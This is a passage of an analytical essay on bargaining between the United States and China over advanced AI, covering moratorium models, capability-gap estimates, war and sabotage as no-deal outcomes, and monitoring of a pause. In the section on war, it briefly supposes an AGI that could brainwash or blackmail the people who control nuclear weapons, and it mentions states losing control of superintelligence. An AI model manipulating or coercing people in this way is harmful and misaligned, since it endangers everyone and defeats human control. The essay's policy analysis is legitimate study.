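The laggard's thresholds are higher because it will probably lose if both states pause, so it has more to gain from taking risks. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader refuses instead. The results differ because the two models assume different kinds of agreement. Aarne and Petrie's agreement preserves a balance of power, so the leader gives up its chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one state still wins after both have paused, and the leader keeps its 80% chance. Their moratorium is more like a safer version of the same contest than a permanent halt, so the laggard is the state that has to be compensated.

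Suppose C is 2. The frontrunner expects 0.8 if both states pause and 0.38 if both race, while the laggard expects 0.2 if both pause and −0.13 if both race. But the laggard expects 0.29 if it races while the frontrunner pauses, so it would break a moratorium that had no side payments. The frontrunner could pay the laggard slightly more than 0.09 for as long as it pauses and still expect about 0.71, much more than in a race. Under Nash's rule, the frontrunner would pay only 0.045, because the rule compares the moratorium with a race and leaves out what the laggard could gain by cheating.

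A moratorium is easier to sustain if losing the race is less disastrous or if uncertainty is greater. With less disastrous losses (W = 0.7), the laggard's lower threshold falls from 3.14 to 1.90. With greater uncertainty (σ = 0.2), evenly matched states will pause together once C is above 0.76, and each will pause alone once C is above 2.16. A government that is unsure whether it could win the race, or whether superintelligence is possible at all, has less reason to run the risk.

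Root (2026) finds in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see C as high. They cite warnings from prominent researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are fairly weak evidence about C. A government can fund a safety institute without thinking a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the public appeals it cites. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates relations between the major powers.

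### How far ahead is the United States?

These models take the leader's chance of winning as an input, but published measurements give its lead in months or test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into an index of AI capability. Between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Ahmed (November 2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months.

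Other figures suggest a closer contest. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by only four months on average. Chinese companies release most of their best models this way. If the leading open-weight model is usually Chinese, the gap between the two countries can hardly be longer than that. But Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies sometimes keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

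China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026. At the time, the top American model scored 1,503 on Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and the top Chinese model scored 1,464. But Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the difference between two scores is meaningful and the percentage gap is not. On the standard chess formula, a 39-point difference means that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This shows that the two models are close in everyday use, but it is little evidence of which state would be first to build a much more powerful system.

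### How fast the follower can catch up

The American lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in model quality. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese counterparts, ChinaTalk reports. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, lets China recover about six and a half of those months.

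In ChinaTalk's view, techniques also reach China in other ways. Chinese companies can buy training data and practice environments for their models a few months after American companies do, at a much lower price. Researchers read each other's blog posts, and spies may steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares budgets in a way that also suggests techniques are reaching China. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

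American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious requests may have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around these measures. If the measures work, China's lag could approach 13 or 14 months, which is ChinaTalk's estimate of what it would be if China could not follow American work.

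A follower that relies on the leader's models can slow down when the leader does. If American companies waited six more months before releasing each model, Chinese companies would get each one to copy six months later, and the gap might stay about the same. A ChinaTalk article predicts that if the United States limited its computing power, or its use of AI to automate AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. This weakens the argument that each state's best reply is always to race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that holds back alone loses a fixed part of its chance of winning, but it would lose less if its rival slowed down as a result.

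### Does being first bring lasting dominance?

Even an accurate measure of the gap would not show how much a lead is worth. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. It expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of building new AI, which could make an early lead worth more. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead.

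Abraham and colleagues note that a country that comes second might benefit from the first mover's efforts. If new techniques spread within months, B would be close to A. In the first illustration above, if B rises from 20 to 70, the extra chance of being first is worth only 7.5, less than the lower cost of 10, so racing is no longer the best reply to restraint. This depends on whether the first powerful system would let its owner stop others from catching up, for example by winning a military advantage before they could copy it. We can't tell from the past gap of about seven months, because no model so far has given a state that kind of advantage.

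Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the terms that states want from an agreement to depend sensitively on the size of the gap between them. But governments do not seem to know how large a gap they need. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China's supposed advantages affects the debate more than measurements do, and that many of these advantages are exaggerated. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

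Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China, so that China does not overtake them. If the leader did this without an agreement, the no-deal outcome would be a race with some checks. How far the leader would slow down depends on how it weighs defeat against catastrophe. In Aarne and Petrie's model, where defeat and catastrophe are equally bad, a leader with an 80% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe would slow down to halve that risk only if this reduced its chance of winning by less than about four percentage points.

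## Is the no-deal outcome war or sabotage?

A race can end before either state has won it, because the state that is falling behind might attack its rival's data centres, or quietly sabotage the rival's AI projects, while it still can. If both governments expect this, each one's no-deal payoff depends on how it would fare in a conflict.

### What a state can expect from a war

The standard account of bargaining before a war comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and the first state wins with probability *p*. The states' expected payoffs from war are therefore *p* − *c*₁ and 1 − *p* − *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs of fighting.

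Neither state will accept less from a deal than it expects from a war. The first state must get at least *p* − *c*₁, and the second will not let it have more than *p* + *c*₂. Any division between these limits is better for both than fighting. Fearon gives the example of two players who can split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight, with an even chance of winning the $100. Each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

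Costs in this model are relative to how much a state values the prize, so a state that cares little about winning has high costs even if it expects little damage.

Fearon's limits show which deals are possible, but not which one the states will choose. With equal bargaining weights, Nash's rule gives the first state its war payoff plus half the combined costs, which comes to

*p* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/2.

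A war can therefore favour either side. Suppose the prize is 100 units and the leader has a 60% chance of winning. The costs below are illustrative, and the second row is the war from the 100-unit example.

| Type of war | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Leader's share | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader wins quickly | 50 | 60 | 10 | −20 | 65 | 35 |
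| The leader has more to lose | 80 | 50 | −20 | −10 | 45 | 55 |

The leader's odds are the same in both rows, so the split differs only because of the costs. An early war might look more like the second row, because the leader has more AI infrastructure for an enemy to destroy. A later war might look more like the first, if the leader had by then used its AI to improve its weapons and defences.

A war between nuclear-armed states could do far more damage than the prize is worth, and then the odds of winning would hardly matter. If the war did 1,000 units of damage to the leader and 1,100 to the follower, the formula would give the leader 110 units. If those damages were swapped, the leader would get 10.

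### Why rational states might still fight

States may go to war even if there is always a deal that both prefer. One of Fearon's explanations is that states hide how strong they are. In 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in north-east Asia, but it could not tell Russia how it might win without spoiling its plan of attack. If both sides are too optimistic, no deal may satisfy them. In the $100 example, two players who are each sure of winning both expect $80 from a fight, so no split of the $100 satisfies both.

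AI could cause the same difficulty, because a state that proved its hacking tools would work against a rival would also help the rival block them.

Fearon's other main answer is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. This matters most when one state is growing stronger. The declining state may then attack even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. It fears the peace terms that a stronger rival will be able to demand, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack later. The rival could promise to be generous, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

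In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell works out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose that a war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and that waiting cuts the declining state's chance of winning by *D*. If that state cares enough about the future, it will fight now when

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the state gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

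Suppose that a leader and a follower can share benefits worth 100 units a year, and that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them. The leader expects an AI breakthrough next year that will cut the follower's chance of winning a war from 40% to 10%. If the follower fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 units a year. After the breakthrough, the leader could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units a year from a war, so it would not settle for less, and the follower could get at most 28. Even if the leader offered the follower all 100 units this year, the follower would do better to fight if it discounts each year's benefits by less than about 5.6% relative to the year before.

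If the breakthrough cut the follower's chance of winning only to 20%, the follower could get up to 36 units a year afterwards and would have no reason to fight. A fall from 40% to 10% spread evenly over three years would not meet Powell's condition in any single year. The risk of war therefore depends on whether AI can cause a large, rapid shift in military power.

Powell finds the same mechanism when a concession strengthens the state that receives it. This matters for AI because the leader might offer the follower chips or models. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a single concession would have to raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to ensure a war. The leader could avoid a shift that large by transferring the chips or models in small instalments.

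Giving away strength can prevent a war. Fearon notes that a rising state may do better to transfer some of the sources of its new power than to face an attack. He compares this to the "compensation" that European states sometimes allowed each other when one of them gained territory. Aarne and Petrie propose chip hardware that could reassure rivals by guaranteeing that a state's AI would not undermine their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power shifted.

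### Does a race invite an attack?

The decisive military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument would be a shift in power of this kind. Against a nuclear power, it would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. Rivals with nuclear weapons would then see the leader's project as a threat to their survival, and to stop it they would have to attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might take this risk if it believed that a limited attack, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, would lead only to a limited war.

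They argue that a state could race without a significant risk of war only under one of three conditions, and they find problems with each:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no need to race either.
- The leader keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because rivals can monitor energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
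- The rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race. But the race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

The third condition is plausible, because a follower whose models are only months behind may well prefer to keep racing, especially if it can copy the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that a follower can keep pace if its espionage works, but may turn to force if it doesn't. By this logic, American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models could make an attack more tempting.

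Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players do not suffer the consequences of a war.

Fearon doubts that AI would shift power so much. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear-armed states. A threatened state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If a rival built a perfect missile defence, the state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory. A surprise strike on all of a state's nuclear weapons would also have to work the first time, without a realistic test. Fearon concludes that a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed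 state that lacks it, and that being second to develop AGI does not justify a pre-emptive attack.

If Fearon is right, the shift in power is too small to meet Powell's condition, at least where a nuclear state's survival is concerned. A state that leads in AI could still gain a great deal of economic and conventional military power. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons.

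In the same collection, the security analyst Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out variables that affect the risk, and the newsletter Import AI summarizes its conclusion as yes, a race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make preventive action more tempting, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when the danger is unclear.

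*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that writers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. It suggests that the United States might reduce the risk just by making its adversaries more confident that it would not trample them. In Powell's model, the follower fights because it cannot trust the leader to be generous later, so even an imperfect assurance could help.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

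The best-known proposal for avoiding both a race and a war relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence for itself, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Expecting this, no state would have much reason to try. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

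"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a situation in which states can and will sabotage each other's AI projects. The term is an analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. In the paper, this is the default situation, so the proposal is also a claim about the no-deal outcome. It does not need a treaty, only a shared understanding that states can and will carry out the sabotage.

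Sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first learn what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed badly. If this was not enough, a state could openly hack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and after that it could bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

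Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would find it very hard to protect itself. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still bribe insiders or sabotage the construction.

In the 100-unit example, suppose that each state could disable the other's projects with little loss to itself, and that neither got anything from advanced AI without a deal. Both no-deal payoffs would then be about zero, and the states would split the gains 50/50. The leader would get 15 units less than if the no-deal outcome were a race, because sabotage would wipe out its lead.

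### Would mutual sabotage work?

A state may not recognise that a rival's project is dangerous until it is too late to act. In the collection on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Sabotage would work against this if it led states to hide their projects.

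Hendrycks and colleagues accept that monitoring rivals and setting thresholds for escalation have no purely technical solution. But they think spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that hacking a company's Slack or its employees' iPhones would be enough in most cases. The threat of sabotage would also give states a way to demand inspections, which would help them distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative.

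Sabotage could also escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising strategy but warns that it risks military escalation. If developers became very good at resisting hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would still work, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that states should improve their ability to hack AI projects, so that they would not need missiles. They also want states to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, and to build data centres far from cities.

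These answers are somewhat at odds. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because training runs are unpredictable, so a victim may not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure. But an attack that the victim mistakes for an ordinary failure will not deter it from trying again. Mueller points out that the victim also cannot deter covert attacks by threatening retaliation if it does not know who is responsible. States would need to make the general threat public while keeping each attack secret. As of July 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a clear American posture on deterring the theft and sabotage of AI systems would fill a significant gap in national strategy. If the United States has not settled how it would respond to sabotage, the shared understanding that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on is at best incomplete.

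Sabotage is also easier while AI development depends on a few enormous data centres. Katzke and Futerman warn that controlling superintelligence could become harder if developers learned to train models across many sites, or needed much less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI-assisted inspections could help in that case. Inspections might help a state detect a project spread across dozens of sites, but that still leaves the problem of disabling it. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, a large-scale attack on many data centres already counts as broader hostilities. If computing became more dispersed, the milder forms of sabotage would be less useful, and a state might have to choose between accepting its rival's project and starting a war.

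Even successful sabotage might only delay AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently, though it could slow the development of the most advanced systems for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either, and they hope it would give states a reason to accept verification and so lead to an agreement.

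Other critics disagree with the approach itself. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear-style deterrence breaks down if the first state to build AGI wins everything, because each state would rush to deploy an unsafe system before its rival could. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that rivals can stop a project before it gets that far, so the disagreement is largely about how reliable sabotage would be. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay responding to their proposal, argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

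### A separate outcome or a risk of racing?

In the 100-unit example, the follower gets 15 units from a race and −10 from a war, and the leader gets 45 from a race and −20 from a war. Neither would start a war just because the talks had failed. War would be the direct result of failed talks only if at least one state preferred it to racing.

Security analysts mostly describe war as something an AI race makes more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Brundage also mentions Taiwan as a flashpoint, and thinks a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding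 strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AI develops. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, neither of which requires a deal.

Theory also supports treating war as a probability. *War Is in the Error Term*, which builds on Fearon's work, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

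Suppose a race has a 20% chance of turning into the war in the 100-unit example. The leader's no-deal payoff is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × (−20) = 32, and the follower's is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−10) = 10. The leader's share falls from 65 to 61. If the leader would win the war quickly, the payoffs are 38 and 8 and its share stays at 65, because its payoff exceeds the follower's by the same amount in the war as in the race. The risk of war affects the gains from agreement more than the leader's share, raising them from 40 units to 58 in the first case and 54 in the second.

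Sabotage is easier to imagine than war as a regular part of a race, because a state can do it secretly and without killing anyone. If sabotage had an even chance of leaving both states with nothing from AI, and the race otherwise ran its course, the no-deal payoffs would be 22.5 units for the leader and 7.5 for the other state. The leader would then get 57.5 units in a deal.

Some of the risk would remain even with a deal. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort against a state building superintelligence. Brundage distinguishes threats of such strikes from ordinary pre-emption because the strikes would respond to the breach of a clear standard. States would still have to subtract the expected losses from enforcement when valuing the deal.

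War is a more plausible direct result of failed talks if the talks take place shortly before a breakthrough that the follower expects to be decisive. Suppose the follower valued certain defeat at −40 units and war at −10. It would rather fight, so the leader would have to expect a war, worth −20 to the leader, instead of a victory. The follower's share would then be 55. But the leader might prefer to stop its project without any agreement, which is the result Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. The no-deal outcome would then be a standstill.

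## Is the no-deal outcome a frozen status quo?

Fear of sabotage could bring both states to a standstill, but so could stalled talks, in which the negotiators keep meeting without agreeing and each state keeps its present models, chips and trade restrictions. In the 100-unit example, this frozen status quo gives the leader 30 units and the follower 20. The leader would then get 55 units in a deal, compared with 65 if the alternative to a deal were a race. Whether 55 is the better estimate depends on whether failed talks would stall or end, and whether the states' positions would really stay frozen during a stall.

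### Stalled talks and ended talks

Nash's theory does not describe how the parties reach a settlement. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected it to models in which two parties take turns proposing a division, which the other can accept or refuse. In one model, the parties have a reason to settle because they dislike delay. In the other, they fear that some outside event will end the talks for good. When these pressures are very weak, both models lead to Nash's division, provided that one measures the gains from the right no-deal payoffs.

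The payoffs that should represent the no-deal outcome depend on what a party risks by refusing an offer. If the only risk is delay, the party receives its impasse payoff, which is whatever it gets while talks continue, for a little longer. If the main risk is that talks collapse, refusing creates a small chance that the party will receive its breakdown payoff, which is whatever it gets once talks have ended.

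Real talks can involve both pressures. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a rule for this case. They set the impasse payoff at zero, and with other impasse payoffs their rule becomes

no-deal payoff = (*r* × impasse payoff + *k* × breakdown payoff) / (*r* + *k*),

where *r* is the rate at which a state discounts future benefits and *k* is the yearly risk that the talks collapse. Suppose that the impasse is the frozen status quo, that a collapse leads to a race, and that both states discount the future by 10% a year.

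| Yearly risk of collapse | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Leader's share | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| 2% | 32.5 | 19.2 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| 10% | 37.5 | 17.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 40% | 42 | 16 | 63 | 37 |

The leader would therefore want the talks to look likely to break down, and the follower would want them to look as if they could go on for years.

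The same theory gives one reason why bargaining weights may be unequal. If delay is the only pressure, each party's weight is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so the more patient party gets more. A leader that discounts the future by 5% a year, facing a follower that discounts it by 10%, has a weight of two-thirds. With the frozen status quo as the no-deal outcome, the leader then gets about 63 units instead of 55. If the risk of collapse is much larger than both discount rates, the weights are nearly equal.

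A party can also end the talks deliberately to take its best alternative. In the 1989 survey, this option matters only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining. Suppose the talks cannot collapse by accident, and the status quo stays frozen until somebody walks out. The leader gets 55 units from a deal and only 45 from a race, so the follower can ignore a threat to leave and race. If a race were worth 60 to the leader, the threat would be believable, and the leader would get exactly 60 from a deal. If the gains were instead measured from the race, the leader would get 72.5, which is its race payoff plus half of what a deal adds over a race.

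### How the distinction changes predicted wages

Economists have applied these ideas to wages. In the standard model of the labour market, an employer and a job applicant bargain as if failing to agree would send the applicant back to searching and the employer back to recruiting. The wage is then a weighted average of what the worker would produce and the value to them of being unemployed. When productivity falls everywhere, other employers pay less too, so being unemployed is worth less, and the wage falls almost as much as productivity.

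Hall and Milgrom (2008), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, object that neither the applicant nor the employer would really leave, because both have spent time finding each other and would lose by starting again. The applicant can only threaten to hold out for a better offer, and the employer can only threaten to delay. The wage should therefore depend on how much each would lose from delay.

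Hall and Milgrom give the example of a strike at General Motors. The union builds up a strike fund and the company builds up stocks of cars, so that each can hold out for longer. Neither side seriously considers ending the relationship for good. Hall and Milgrom would expect the wage to stay the same if a law made it more expensive for the company to dismiss its strikers.

In Hall and Milgrom's 2007 manuscript of the article, the standard model predicts that wages fall by 93 cents for each dollar that productivity falls, and their own model predicts 69 cents. Employers bear more of the loss in their model, so they recruit less and unemployment rises more. If the value of workers' output falls by 1%, unemployment rises from 5.5% to about 5.8% in the standard model and to 6.6% in theirs.

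The 69 cents is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Hall and Milgrom allow a small chance each day that the job disappears during the bargaining, so the outside labour market has some influence. They set this chance at 0.55% to make their model match the part of the swings in American unemployment that productivity explains. If the chance were 100%, the threats in their model would be the same as in the standard one. They also found no academic research on how employers and applicants settle pay, although they cite laboratory experiments that support the distinction between stalling and leaving.

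The comparison still seems to fit two leading AI powers. Each would lose a great deal by giving up on an agreement, and neither can find a substitute for the other. A government that walks out of a summit can come back the next year. On this reasoning, what each state receives during a long impasse should matter more than what it would receive after a final break.

### What happens while diplomats talk

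A strike stops the factory, but AI companies keep training models during talks unless their governments have already told them to stop. The impasse would therefore be a continuing race, and the breakdown would be whatever ended the race, such as one state's victory or a war. The figures of 30 and 20 fit neither situation.

The no-deal outcome changes over time even if the gap between the two states holds steady. If Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones, the ranking does not change from one year to the next, but both states have more capable systems each year, and any danger that comes with those systems grows too.

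If the no-deal outcome is shifting in one state's favor, that state has a reason to stall. Suppose the figures for the frozen status quo describe the two states' prospects today, but two more years of development would give the leader its full advantage from a race. The leader would get 55 units from a deal today and 65 from a deal in two years. Ignoring what it earns in the meantime, it would rather wait unless it discounts the future by more than about 8% a year. At 5% a year, it would accept a deal today only if it got more than about 58.7 units. A follower that expected to catch up would stall for the same reason.

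The leader would also have to want a freeze. In the 100-unit example, it gets 45 units from a race and 30 from a standstill, so it would keep building. But it would prefer to freeze if a race had more than about a 10% chance of ending in the shared catastrophe, in which each state loses 100 units. At 20%, a race would be worth 0.8 × 45 − 20 = 16 units to the leader and 0.8 × 15 − 20 = −8 to the follower, so both would prefer to freeze.

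### Agreeing a pause first

Even if both states prefer a freeze, neither can rely on the other to stop without an agreement. They could negotiate in two steps, first agreeing on a pause with inspections and then bargaining over how to share the gains from AI. The frozen status quo would then be the no-deal outcome in the second talks, but only until the pause expired or one of the states left it.

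The exit terms of the first agreement therefore affect how the second divides the gains. Suppose both states prefer the pause to a race with a 20% chance of catastrophe and discount the future by 10% a year. If the pause has a fixed end date and the later talks fail, each state expects the frozen status quo until that date and the race afterwards.

| If the later talks fail, the pause | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Leader's share | Follower's share |
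|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ends | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Ends in five years | 21.7 | 3.5 | 59.1 | 40.9 |
| Ends in one year | 17.4 | −5.2 | 61.3 | 38.7 |
| Has just ended | 16 | −8 | 62 | 38 |

The follower loses ground as the end date approaches, so it would want to settle early or make the pause open-ended.

A right to withdraw leaves the pause in place until one state uses it, whereas an end date restores the race unless both states act to extend the pause. In this example neither state would gain by leaving, so the right would not change the split unless the leader came to believe that the chance of catastrophe was below 10%.

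In his July 2026 paper on exit conditions, Finke recommends an end date and a withdrawal clause. The limits on AI would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering preparation for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the states could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

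Finke chose the four months in case a state outside the agreement began to build a data centre large enough to match the signatories. The signatories would then need time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

These terms are fairly short for arms control. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term and a six-month notice period. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally does not let a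 state withdraw on its own. Two governments that wanted the freeze to be a firm fallback could therefore leave out the exit clause, though this might make them less willing to sign.

Finke's proposal would not freeze AI completely either. It limits the computing power developers may use to train a model, and he expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under the limit. The more these improvements matter, the more the "frozen" fallback resembles a slower race.

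Plan A (2026), a scenario from the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has a similar order of events. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt development in 2035, when AI has matched the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause they declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, train models only at audited sites and make their research transparent. Open research would share some of the gains directly, because the follower could learn from the leader's work. The fallback in talks about the remaining gains would depend on when the talks took place. Before 2035 both states would still be developing AI, although under an agreement, and after 2035 they would be in a pause with a known end.

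### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines whether a pause like this would hold. He models a leader and a follower that each either pause or advance. Each state values survival at 1 and complete control of AI at a further 4. The two states share control equally unless one breaks out alone. Gan subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

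| What the state does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances secretly | Pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances secretly | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race. A state that refuses the agreement also gets the race payoff of 1.0. The race is therefore the no-deal outcome, and the pause is what the states gain by agreeing.

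Gan stresses that these inputs, including all the national values, are illustrative. No evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Monitoring can make the pause hold if it detects cheating in time for the other state to restart development. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each state, because that is how much more a state gets from the pause than from a race.

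A pause becomes harder to monitor the longer it lasts. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from the leader's advances and it has less to learn as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and takes less time to reach the leader's level. That leaves inspectors less time to find it, and the states must pay for more intensive monitoring.

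| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each state | What the pause is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, and both states would rather race. The gap in capability between them is the same as on the first day.

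The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the states could not support a pause at all. If restarting development after catching a cheat took two months, the pause could last until month 10.9. If both states also had to do the same amount of safety research, it could last until month 25.5. All of these dates fall well short of the five years in Plan A, although Gan's example covers a proposed pause of only three years.

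The result also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan assumes that a follower wins control by overtaking the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months before restarting would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating. His time limit would apply only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for military reasons.

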